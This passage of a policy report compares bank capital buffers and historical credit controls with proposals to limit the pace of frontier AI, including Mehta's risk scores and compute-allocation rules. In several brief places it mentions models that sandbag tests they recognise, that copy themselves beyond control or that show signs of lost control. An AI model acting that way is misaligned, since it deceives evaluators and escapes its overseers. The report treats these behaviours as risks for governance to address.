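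Evidence from the rest of Europe is broader but less informative about booms. Bedayo and Galán (2024), in *The impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on credit*, followed 170 banks in 25 European Union countries from the end of 2013 to the end of 2020. When a country raised its buffer, only the banks with the least spare capital cut lending, and only briefly. Banks with plenty of capital tended to lend more later.

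However, European countries mostly raised their buffers when credit was subdued. Bedayo and Galán counted 38 decisions to increase the buffer before the pandemic, and only two came when the credit gap exceeded the level at which the Basel formula calls for one. The other 36 don't show how well a higher buffer restrains a boom, because the indicator did not signal one. The United States provides no evidence either, because it has never raised its buffer.

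Buffer increases since the pandemic have had similarly small effects. Miettinen and Nier's 2025 review for the International Monetary Fund cites a study of these increases in Europe that found no significant effect on overall lending. Banks with little spare capital did cut back somewhat, as did lenders to firms that relied on a single bank. Miettinen and Nier see this as good news because it means officials can build a buffer in normal times without depriving the economy of credit, but the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use buffers to slow growth.

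An older study found almost the reverse of the Spanish result. According to Bedayo and Galán, Claessens and colleagues (2013) studied 2,800 banks in 48 countries and found that countercyclical measures restrained banks' borrowing during expansions but did not help in downturns. But such cross-country studies usually record only whether a country used a measure, not how strict it was, and they combine capital rules with very different tools, including reserve requirements and outright limits on credit growth. The Spanish and Swiss studies are better evidence about buffers in particular because they compare offers or loans to the same kind of borrower under one known rule.

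### Did buffers soften the bust?

The Spanish reserves proved much more useful after the crisis began in 2008. Between early 2008 and the end of 2009, the credit that banks had committed to the average firm in the sample shrank by 27%, but firms whose banks had entered the crisis with larger reserves lost less. In the 2017 version of the study, one extra percentage point of buffer meant 9 percentage points more credit for a firm, 6 points more employment and a 1-point higher chance of survival.

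During the boom, firms could switch banks easily, so the provisions did them no harm but also did little to slow lending. Switching then became difficult because banks granted applications from new customers almost 30% less often than they had in good times. Firms could no longer make up for a weak bank by going to a stronger one, so the amount of capital their existing bank had mattered a great deal.

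When the Bank of Spain cut the minimum size of the reserves in late 2008, the banks with the smallest reserves benefited most, and they too lent more than they otherwise would have. But the extra credit went mainly to small firms and firms with little capital of their own. Jiménez and colleagues thought this was consistent with "gambling for resurrection", in which a bank close to failure makes risky loans because only a lucky win can save it. Banks that had built large reserves before the crisis instead gave most of their support to long-standing customers and firms with good credit records. Loosening a rule for institutions that are already weak therefore seems to work less well than making them prepare in advance.

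The reserves were also too small. They averaged about 1.2% of banks' assets at the end of 2007. They softened the first part of the bust, but Miettinen and Nier note that the losses eventually used them up. In 2012 Spain had to ask other euro area governments for money to rescue its banks.

A smaller experiment in Slovenia gave similar results. The central bank introduced a temporary deduction from banks' capital in 2006, which in effect made them hold a buffer, and removed it in 2008. According to a study that Miettinen and Nier review, firms received about 11% more credit if their bank's buffer was one percentage point larger. Most of the extra credit went to firms likely to repay.

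### The releases of March 2020

The pandemic was the first real test of the Basel buffer itself. Most of the 17 jurisdictions that had a buffer released all of it, and six kept some in place. The euro area had very little to release, because its countercyclical buffer was 0.1% of banks' risk-weighted assets before the pandemic, according to GlobalCapital's *Banks question capital buffers after stressful year*. European authorities therefore also reduced other capital requirements, and many of the studies measure the effect of the whole package.

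Almost all of these studies find that releases supported lending, but they disagree about how much. Bedayo and Galán estimate that a release raised loan growth by up to 0.65 percentage points at the banks with the least spare capital, and that the effect lasted about nine months. They also report that Dursun-de Neef and colleagues (2023) found that banks in countries that released the buffer increased their lending by 5.6 percentage points more than banks elsewhere. Avezum and colleagues (2021), also cited there, compared each country with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without a release, and found about one percentage point more credit to households. The studies measured different kinds of lending in different ways, so averaging their results would be misleading, and they are better evidence that releases increased lending than of how much.

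Officials can free capital by lowering a requirement or by letting banks fall below it for a while, and banks responded very differently to the two. Couaillier, Reghezza and colleagues (2022), in *How to release capital requirements during a pandemic*, examined both in the euro area. Authorities formally cut some requirements, including the countercyclical buffer where there was one. Supervisors also let banks operate below their "guidance", extra capital that supervisors expect a bank to hold but can't legally require.

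The formal cuts led banks, especially those with little capital to spare, to lend more to firms, and the extra money didn't go to firms already in trouble. The permission to go below the guidance had no significant effect. Couaillier and colleagues suggest several reasons. Banks didn't know when they would have to rebuild the capital. Supervisors gave the permission in March but didn't explain until the end of July, when the surge in firms' borrowing was mostly over, that it would last until at least the end of 2022. Also, falling below the guidance had never automatically restricted dividends, so the permission didn't remove a penalty that banks feared.

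Banks were just as reluctant to use the buffers that remained in force. In *Caution do not cross*, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues studied 376 euro area banks. The quarter closest to their buffers, with about 2.6 percentage points of capital or less to spare, lent about 3.5% less to firms than other banks did. Compared with firms that mostly used other banks, firms that had relied on these banks borrowed about 2.5% less in total and reduced their staff by almost 1%. State loan guarantees offset part of the damage.

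Many banks treated the top of the buffer as a minimum, even though the penalties for dipping into it were mild. Lang and Menno offer an explanation in *A structural model of capital buffer usability*. In their model, a bank that enters its buffer may suffer stigma, for example because investors take it as a sign of weakness. They prove that even very slight stigma is enough to make banks avoid using much of the buffer. If officials cut the requirement for every bank at once, no bank has to single itself out by entering its buffer.

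This evidence doesn't show how buffers would perform in a severe banking crisis. In 2020 governments guaranteed loans, central banks provided cheap funding, and supervisors discouraged dividends. The better studies control for these measures, but the measures also helped keep banks' losses small. Miettinen and Nier point out that larger losses could have changed the result in either direction. Banks might have been too frightened to lend even with a lower requirement, or releasing the buffers might have helped more because the requirement would have constrained more banks.

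### Britain's corset, 1973–1980

A direct limit on bank growth is closer to a throttle than any buffer is. The best-known example is the Bank of England's Supplementary Special Deposits scheme, nicknamed the corset. Britain removed its older lending ceilings in 1971, and bank lending and the money supply then grew very quickly. By late 1973 the government wanted to slow this growth without raising interest rates further.

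The corset restricted the money that banks raised to finance their lending. The Bank of England limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits and similar borrowing could grow from a recent average. When the scheme began in December 1973, the limit was 8% over the first six months and 1.5% a month after that. Officials could change the limits or suspend the scheme. They suspended it in early 1975, brought it back from November 1976 to August 1977 with the limit for the first six months cut to 3%, and used it again from June 1978 to June 1980.

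A bank could legally grow faster than its limit allowed, but it had to deposit part of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. At first the bank had to deposit 5% of any excess up to 1% over the limit, 25% of the excess between 1% and 3%, and 50% of anything beyond that. The Bank of England later widened the lower bands.

The top rate was close to a prohibition. To lend another £100, a bank had to raise about £200 of deposits, pay interest on all of it and hand half to the Bank of England. If depositors wanted 12%, the £100 loan cost £24 a year to finance, so the bank had to charge more than 24% to make a profit. Banks mostly stayed out of that band.

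Banks also found ways around the corset. The most important used commercial bills, which are short-term IOUs issued by companies. Normally a company would borrow from a bank, which got the money from depositors. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill, the bank could guarantee it for a fee, and an investor with spare cash could buy it. The company still got its money, the investor still held something almost as safe as a deposit, and the bank still carried the risk of default. But neither the loan nor the deposit appeared on the bank's balance sheet, so the corset didn't count them. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, companies could also borrow pounds from banks abroad, which made the limit even easier to avoid.

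Another problem was that the prospect of the corset encouraged some growth. Each bank's allowance started from its recent size, so a bank that expected the corset to return could gain room by taking in extra deposits beforehand.

When the scheme ended in June 1980, much of the hidden business reappeared in the official figures. The government's main measure of the money supry rose by about 5% in July and another 3% in August, although its target for growth over a full year was only 7–11%. Most of this rise probably came from companies and investors replacing bills with ordinary loans and deposits, which the statistics did count, rather than from a rush of new lending. The figures had therefore overstated both the corset's effect while it was in force and the danger of removing it.

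It is hard to say how much borrowing the corset prevented. Money growth slowed after the first activation, but Britain was also entering a recession and several smaller banks were failing, so lending would have slowed anyway. Nobody has loan-by-loan data for the corset like those in the Spanish register. The best-supported conclusion is that the corset held down the quantity it measured by much more than it held down credit.

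### The American credit controls of 1980

The United States used a cruder limit for a shorter time. In March 1980, with inflation above 14%, President Jimmy Carter invoked a 1969 law that let the Federal Reserve control credit directly. The Fed asked banks to limit loan growth to between 6% and 9% that year. This guideline was voluntary, but the Fed had many ways to put pressure on a bank that ignored it. The Fed also required lenders to hold an interest-free deposit with it equal to 15% of any increase in certain consumer loans, mainly credit cards and unsecured personal loans. Car and home loans were exempt. Similar rules applied to money market funds, which were drawing savers away from banks.

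The 15% deposit wasn't very expensive. A lender had to raise about $118 to lend $100, so if it paid 15% for its money, the loan cost it $17.65 a year instead of $15. Yet lenders stopped issuing new cards and tightened their terms. Many people thought the president was asking them not to borrow at all, and some cut up their credit cards and mailed the pieces to the White House. Consumer credit shrank, and bank loan growth fell well below the guideline.

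The economy contracted at an annual rate of about 8% in the second quarter of 1980. The Fed began to relax the controls in May and announced in early July that it would remove them. Borrowing and the economy recovered in the second half of the year, while inflation remained high. By the end of 1980 the Fed had raised interest rates back to around their spring peak, and a longer recession began the following summer. Congress let the 1969 law lapse in 1982.

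The controls were only partly to blame for the slump. A recession had already begun in January, and the interest rate that banks charged their best customers reached 20% in April. But consumer borrowing fell too suddenly, and too much of the fall came in the weeks after the announcement, for interest rates alone to be a convincing explanation. The controls slowed credit much more than the Fed had intended. Nobody could have predicted the combined effect of the charge and the presidential speech from the size of the charge, which was small.

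*The History of Cyclical Macroprudential Policy in the United States* (Elliott, Feldberg and Lehnert, 2013) places this episode in a long series of American attempts to restrain credit, including limits on the terms of consumer loans and a voluntary programme for lenders during the Korean War. Its preliminary statistical results suggested that tightening such measures lowered consumer debt but loosening them didn't raise it. The buffer studies found the opposite pattern. Unlike a higher capital requirement, many of the older American rules directly restricted who could borrow and on what terms, which may be why tightening them had more effect.

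### Making growth costlier or forbidding it

A buffer makes lending growth slightly more expensive and lets each bank decide how much to grow, while a ceiling limits growth directly, without fixing what the limit will cost banks and borrowers. In practice the difference is one of degree. Neither the corset nor the American controls made lending above the limit illegal, and a buffer of 50% of risk-weighted assets would stop most lending, as a ban would.

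At the levels regulators have used, buffers do little economic harm. Miettinen and Nier cite estimates that a rise of one percentage point in banks' capital ratios lowers GDP by at most 0.02% to 0.35%, depending on the study. The harm is small partly because banks and their customers barely change what they do, so the same buffers can't be expected to slow lending much. Bank regulators can accept this because the banks still have the capital when the boom ends.

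An AI throttle has no such built-in second benefit. If officials put a modest charge on capabilities research, and companies that expect enormous profits from being first pay it, development continues at almost the same speed. The charge would protect people only if the money funded something useful, such as safety research or better defences. For slowing development, the evidence from banking favours a limit on quantity, or a charge high enough to have the same effect.

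Ceilings, though, have two weaknesses that are serious for a throttle. Officials need to choose the right number, and in 1980 the Fed discovered within weeks that it had restrained borrowing far too much. A ceiling also needs to cover close substitutes for whatever it restricts. Substitution weakened buffers too, as Spanish firms changed banks and Swiss banks turned to business loans. Branches of foreign banks can also take over some of the lending when domestic banks face a stricter rule. But a buffer still makes the banks it covers safer when business moves elsewhere, whereas a ceiling has then failed at its only purpose. Officials may not notice the failure, because they aren't measuring the activity where it has moved.

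The research on ceilings is also much weaker than the research on buffers. The British and American episodes have no comparison group, and both took place amid high inflation and recession, so they are better evidence of how a ceiling can go wrong than of how much it slows lending growth. The designers of an AI throttle could at least avoid basing limits on recent activity, as the British corset did. If each AI company's limit depended on how much compute it had recently used for research, every company that expected the limit would have a reason to use as much as possible before it took effect.

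## How closely does frontier AI resemble a credit boom?

Frontier AI resembles a credit boom in how risk builds up, but regulators would find that risk much harder to measure and might be unable to repair the damage afterwards. The resemblance is close enough to justify copying the routine of bank regulation, in which officials regularly review an indicator and explain their decisions. It doesn't justify copying bank regulators' numbers, or assuming that a limit on AI would protect people as bank capital does.

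### What the two have in common

In both industries, companies can together create a danger that none of them creates alone. Anthropic made a related point in the prospectus for its share sale, warning that an accident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

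Banks are more tightly connected than AI companies. They lend to each other, so when one fails, others lose money under contracts that a supervisor can read. AI companies mostly share weaknesses through looser links, such as overlapping training data, common cloud providers and staff who move between them. Mehta lists these links but accepts that nobody can yet measure how much they matter. Bank supervisors needed decades of standard reports before they could measure the links between banks.

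Competition also puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. A bank that stops lending early in a boom may lose customers for years before anyone can tell that it was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, however, the company adopted its short waiting period alone.

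In both a credit boom and frontier AI development, the benefits come early, and the harm comes later and falls partly on other people. A lender books its profit and a family gets its house years before the loan goes bad. An AI company is paid for a more capable model today, while the harm from a successor that is misused or can't be controlled may fall on people who never used either model.

Regulators also know much less than the companies do. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, the law professor Paech recalls that before 2008 some $60 trillion of bank-like business had grown almost entirely out of regulators' sight. He argues that governments should impose reporting duties on digital companies before a crisis, because officials can't act on risks they don't know about.

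### Mehta's Basel rules for AI

Mehta develops the comparison furthest, proposing an "early warning and response system" for models that AI companies use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group specializing in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a plan would be ready for steps such as cutting a model off from the network. Mehta also adapts six parts of bank regulation.

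| Banking mechanism | What it does for banks | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Riskier assets require more capital | Riskier models require more safety testing and independent audits |
| Surcharges on the largest banks | Banks whose failure would endanger the system hold extra capital | Frontier companies and major compute providers face the strictest rules, small projects very light ones |
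| Countercyclical buffer | Requirements rise as system-wide credit risk builds up | Requirements tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods |
| Standard public disclosure | Investors and rivals can compare banks' risks | Companies publish their compute use, safety results and number of incidents |
| Living wills | Banks plan how to close down without causing a wider crisis | Companies plan how to shut down or retire a dangerous model |
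| Expertise at central banks | Officials can check what banks tell them | Government experts in machine learning can check what AI companies tell them |

Some of this already partly exists. For example, the EU's AI Act sets special duties for the most powerful models, and Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own technical experts. Mehta found no counterpart to the countercyclical controls.

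Three scores would determine how strict the requirements are for a given model. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage the model could do if it behaved badly:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other software that it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry at the time. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score almost zero because it has no reach, so Mehta sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability.

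Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its faults:

CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each group of testers i, h is the hours they spent testing, ι (iota) is a weight for their independence from the company, and α (alpha) is a weight for their access. Testers who can examine the model's internals get an access weight of 1.0, while those who can only use it as an ordinary customer get 0.2.

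The third score, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a model consistently refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, even under attack or during long tasks. Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining these results.

Mehta's worked example is a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers inside an AI company use as a research agent. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He sets its autonomy at 0.70, because it can use many tools but can't release code by itself, and its reach at 0.15, because other systems use some of the software it works on. The central estimate is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10²⁵.

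However, the company has revealed only part of what the model can access, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures so that secrecy puts the company at a disadvantage. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which places Model X in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. The central estimate would have put it below that tier.

The company has also tested Model X less than its raw hours suggest:

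| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours, so the company is 412 short. Closing the gap would take almost 1,400 more hours from its own staff but only 412 from fully independent testers with complete access, so the weighting gives companies a good reason to bring in outside testers.

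Model X's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its safe behaviour weakens during long tasks. The company must restrict the model's network access and stop it writing to the shared software system until an independent audit. It also can't give the model more users or tools until outsiders have tested it further. Mehta chose these thresholds for illustration, and a pilot would have to set the real ones.

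One further rule would apply to whole companies and another to the industry. A company whose failure or compromise would affect the wider AI sector would be classed as a "Systemically Important AI Institution" and face requirements scaled to its total footprint. Requirements would also tighten when a Capability Surge Index, Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap, showed the industry speeding up.

The first score has a flaw for this last purpose because its autonomy component is relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a competitor released an agent so autonomous that officials had to halve Model X's autonomy score, the upper estimate for Model X would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the strictest tier without having changed. If every company's models became more autonomous at the same rate, their scores wouldn't rise. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate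 for overseeing a whole industry, but it would hide part of the shared increase that a regulator with this purpose most needs to see. The Basel Committee avoided a similar problem by choosing a trend that adjusts too slowly to follow a credit boom upwards. A fixed scale for autonomy and reach would avoid the problem here.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank's books have to balance, so an auditor who finds unrecorded losses knows how far the bank has overstated its capital. Mehta acknowledges that capability has no such accounting rule. Nobody can add up the capabilities of two models, and a company can copy a model without using up the original. An auditor could count compute, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model once researchers find a better method. Unlike mortgages, models can also distort the measurement. Mehta cites evidence that they can deliberately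 do badly on tests they recognise.

Bank figures are less reliable than they seem, because they depend on risk weights, and banks have used favourable assumptions to reduce those weights. The Basel Committee eventually limited how far a bank's own estimates could lower its capital requirement. Still, a bank and its supervisor are arguing about the riskiness of loans that both can see, whereas an AI regulator may have to argue about whether a dangerous capability exists.

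Mehta also writes that no market continuously reprices the risk of an AI company. That is not entirely right, because several companies that develop frontier AI now have publicly traded shares, whose prices change throughout the trading day. Google's parent and Meta have had them for years, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, after SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

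A share price is a poor measure of the risk to the public, however. Anthropic's prospectus spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described weighing such dangers against the technology's promise as a unique challenge for investors. The shares still ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have judged the risks to their own money correctly, since they can't lose more than they paid. Harm to everyone else affects the price only if investors expect the company to pay for it, and faster progress may well push the price up. People who lend to a bank, by contrast, charge it more interest when they think it might fail, and regulators can use that extra interest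 as a warning sign.

Insurance might provide a more useful price. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has long made insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier companies pool their risks in a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents because its members' money would be at stake. Either proposal could reveal which risks experts consider largest. But no insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, so the premiums would leave out the worst cases.

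Banking also has a lender of last resort. When a sound bank runs out of cash because its depositors panic, the central bank can create money and lend it the same day. The countercyclical buffer had this support in 2020 and has never operated without it. A government could rescue an AI company's finances too. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for such rescues if the AI boom collapses. But money can't recall a model that has copied itself to other computers or undo an attack it has carried out. Mehta's closest substitute for a lender of last resort is shutdown plans and specialist groups prepared in advance. Paech supports that kind of preparation, noting that authorities handled Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in a fairly orderly way because they had procedures ready, but had to improvise when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

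AI progress may also never go into reverse. A credit boom ends when borrowers repay or default, and debt then falls relative to the economy, as Spain's did for years. Mehta answers that even if AI capability only rises, progress still speeds up and slows down, because the gaps between generations of models vary. Regulators could adjust a limit in response to that variation, but a slower year doesn't remove the capabilities that arrived in a faster one. Officials who watched only the speed could relax the limit while the models in use were more dangerous than ever. Officials would also have less time to decide than bank regulators do, since Mehta expects AI's surges to last weeks or quarters rather than years.

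The most serious difference is that the worst AI failure might be permanent. Banking crises cause years of unemployment and lost income, but economies eventually recover and regulators learn from the crisis. The Basel Committee could base its thresholds on two dozen earlier crises. AI regulators have no comparable record, and they will never get one if humanity can't recover from the first catastrophe. People disagree about how likely this is. Anyone who takes it seriously should accept more false alarms than a bank regulator would, even though each one delays useful products and research.

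Paech also identifies a political difference. After 2008, financial supervisors in different countries could at least agree that they wanted stability. Governments that regulate digital technology disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and better technical standards won't settle that disagreement. He is writing about the digital economy in general, and governments may find it easier to agree on preventing an AI catastrophe. But they would still have to agree on how much progress to give up to prevent one.

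### Would Mehta's scores give false assurance?

Mehta raises the strongest objection to his own proposal. The scores are estimates based on other estimates, AI may change too quickly for supervisors to form a judgement, and the US agencies he has in mind show little interest in enforcing such rules. Officials could end up with ratios, tiers and buffers that look rigorous but lack the conditions that make them work in banking, and a company in the lowest tier might then seem safe when nobody knew whether it was.

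He replies that he borrows what the banking rules do, not their exact form. He also presents the scores as a way to gather measurements. Pilot exercises would calibrate the scores and could prove them wrong. The exercises would simulate events such as an insider stealing a model or several companies' capabilities surging at once. Organisers would measure how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how many companies applied the recommended fixes, how long an intruder went unnoticed and how well companies disclosed what had happened.

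These exercises are good tests of an emergency service, but they don't test the scores. An exercise could go perfectly even if the robustness score had no connection with how models behave in real use. To test for a connection, somebody would have to record the scores of many models and check later whether the low-scoring ones caused more incidents. The Basel Committee at least checked the credit gap against past crises before recommending its formula.

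The reply therefore works for the reporting system but, so far, not for the numbers. Officials could reduce the danger by treating a bad score as enough reason to demand more testing, but never treating a good score as enough reason to waive a safeguard. If a bad score turned out to be mistaken, the company would lose some time.

### Making society safer or making AI slower

A capital buffer helps a bank survive losses and slows its growth only indirectly. A limit on the pace of AI development delays more capable models, but society will be just as vulnerable to them when they arrive unless somebody uses the delay to prepare.

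Bank regulators have tools of both kinds. Besides the buffer, the Basel Committee mentions limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home or the borrower's income. A limit of 80% of the home's value, for instance, allows a loan of at most £160,000 on a £200,000 house. A throttle is closer to these rules than to the buffer, because they restrict lending itself. But they don't cap total lending, which can keep growing as house prices rise.

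Mehta's "buffers" belong to neither kind. They are conditions for using Model X, intended to make an accident less likely. Banks can use up their capital to cover losses, but these restrictions don't store anything that could absorb harm. Since Model X is a research agent, freezing its tools and users might also slow the company's research, but nothing in the example stops the company from training a more capable successor.

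The closest thing to bank capital in AI policy may be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its software fails has a reserve to draw on, whichever company's model caused the failure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes building this resilience from efforts to change what AI systems can do or who may use them.

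Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. (They don't compare resilience to bank capital; that is this report's interpretation.) They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on controlling the models. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. In their view, AI executives and critics who rely mainly on slowing capabilities both overlook this constraint. They accept, however, that slowing change can gain valuable time.

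Their optimism about the pace depends partly on what AI can't yet do. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. This is useful evidence about whether AI can do research independently, but companies can speed up a great deal by automating just the coding and routine experiments. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that this has already happened there.

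Resilience is also attracting more money than the word "neglected" implies. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That money still has to be turned into working defences, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that America's critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks.

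Greater resilience would be worth having even if officials misread every indicator of AI progress, because secure software and tested backups also protect people from ordinary criminals and accidents. But these improvements take years to spread through thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments, and they would offer little protection against a catastrophe that destroyed the institutions meant to respond. The case for a throttle is strongest for dangers that could arrive before those defences are ready or that no defence could contain. Where defences could work but aren't ready, the length of a delay should depend on how long particular defenders need, so officials would have to find out who those defenders are and whether they have the money to prepare in that time.

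## What exactly would an AI throttle limit?

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three kinds of limit that a regulator could place on AI development. Input limits restrict the resources, such as compute, that companies put into development. Speed limits restrict how quickly one model helps to build the next, allowing only a limited amount of progress at a time. Safety gates restrict which models companies may build and use, halting development until a company meets a safety standard. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

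Leicht distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. Someone who opposes detailed safety rules may still want slower progress, to give institutions and cyberdefenders time to react. He also expects the speed of AI to alarm politicians eventually. If no workable limit is ready by then, he thinks they will do something blunt, such as shutting down one or two companies or banning new models.

A throttle needs to limit a quantity that outsiders can check and officials can change gradually. Research compute and waiting times qualify. Safety gates are harder to check and adjust, because somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough, but they come closest to limiting the danger itself.

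### Limits on research compute

Besides experiments and training runs, research compute powers the AI models that help a company's researchers. Researchers with no compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

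Suppose a company reduces the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 15%. Its research compute falls to 23% of what it was, and if labour stays the same, progress continues at about half its former speed. The slowdown would probably be larger, because labour includes the work of AI models as well as people, and the models run on the same chips. If labour fell as much as compute, progress would also drop to 23% of its former speed.

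*how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, similarly estimates that a takeoff (the period when AI progress speeds up because AI is doing the research) would be about six times slower with a tenth of the research compute. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

Tadepalli also argues that compute explains more of the recent acceleration than METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests. METR attributed 80% of the company's speedup to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and when Tadepalli accounts for that, AI's share falls below half. If this is right, a compute limit would restrain much of what has been speeding Anthropic up.

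A limit on compute would work badly if AI researchers could find much better methods with few experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. But the forecast is least useful for the scenario that most worries supporters of a throttle, a takeoff driven by software alone, because the model rules it out by assuming that new methods come from experimental compute.

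In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that each frontier company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. Together, these minimums would cap capabilities research at 5% of compute, or 5,000 chips for a company with the equivalent of 100,000. The company could still earn money from the 70,000 chips that serve customers, so the rule would cost it less than leaving chips idle.

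A company might use its customers to get around the rule. It could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it could train new models on records of what customers did. Lifland and colleagues would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors inside the company would check that the customers were real and that nothing from their use of the models went into training. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be sufficient.

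Officials could tighten the rule by raising the minimum share of compute reserved for customers. A 100% minimum would be a pause, since any compute that customers didn't use would have to sit idle. Even then, companies could generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

Publication solves a different problem. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research because much research is both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and a better product. If companies had to publish everything they did with their safety compute, a company that secretly used it for capabilities research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

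However, companies would be reluctant to test their production systems in public, and safety research on other systems may be less relevant. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a minimum of only 5%, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities. Auditors could let researchers withhold sensitive details, such as a model's design. Officials would raise the minimum to 25% once the arrangement produced useful safety research. Even then, they assume that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the real limit on capabilities research would be nearer 10%.

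The extra compute for safety could come from the compute that serves customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic version. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

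This argument against slowing research may be weaker than it looks, because the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone. We can therefore learn little from the model about delays longer than those deadlines allow. The benefit also depends on how quickly safety researchers can turn compute into protection. If safety work needs time more than compute, delaying capabilities would look better.

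A limit set as a percentage also becomes looser as companies grow. If a company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old level a little over two years after a cut from 66% to 15%. Officials would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, mentions a limit of 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026. Unlike the British corset, a limit based on spending at a past date gives companies no reason to expand before it takes effect.

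Officials could also tax research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a separate cap on any single training run in case a company evades the cap on its total. The hard cap is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a model that escapes control, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually, to give society time to adapt. Officials could vary the tax rate or how fast the cap rises, so they wouldn't have to guess the best moment for a complete pause. Evidence from bank buffers suggests the tax would need to be very high to slow any company down.

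### How to account for a company's compute

All these limits depend on knowing how a company uses its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular public reports on compute use, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also records the code and data, and links to any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. For customers' use of a model, the log records how much text the model processed and whether the company later trained on that text. It includes the full transcript unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep one. When staff use a model, the log links to any research jobs that the model launched.

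The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a newer chip did the work of three H100s, 1,000 hours on it would count as 3,000. Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training runs and the internal use of AI for any of these. Finally, the company estimates how much compute sat idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet switched on.

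Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Their example shows a company before and after it moves compute out of capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
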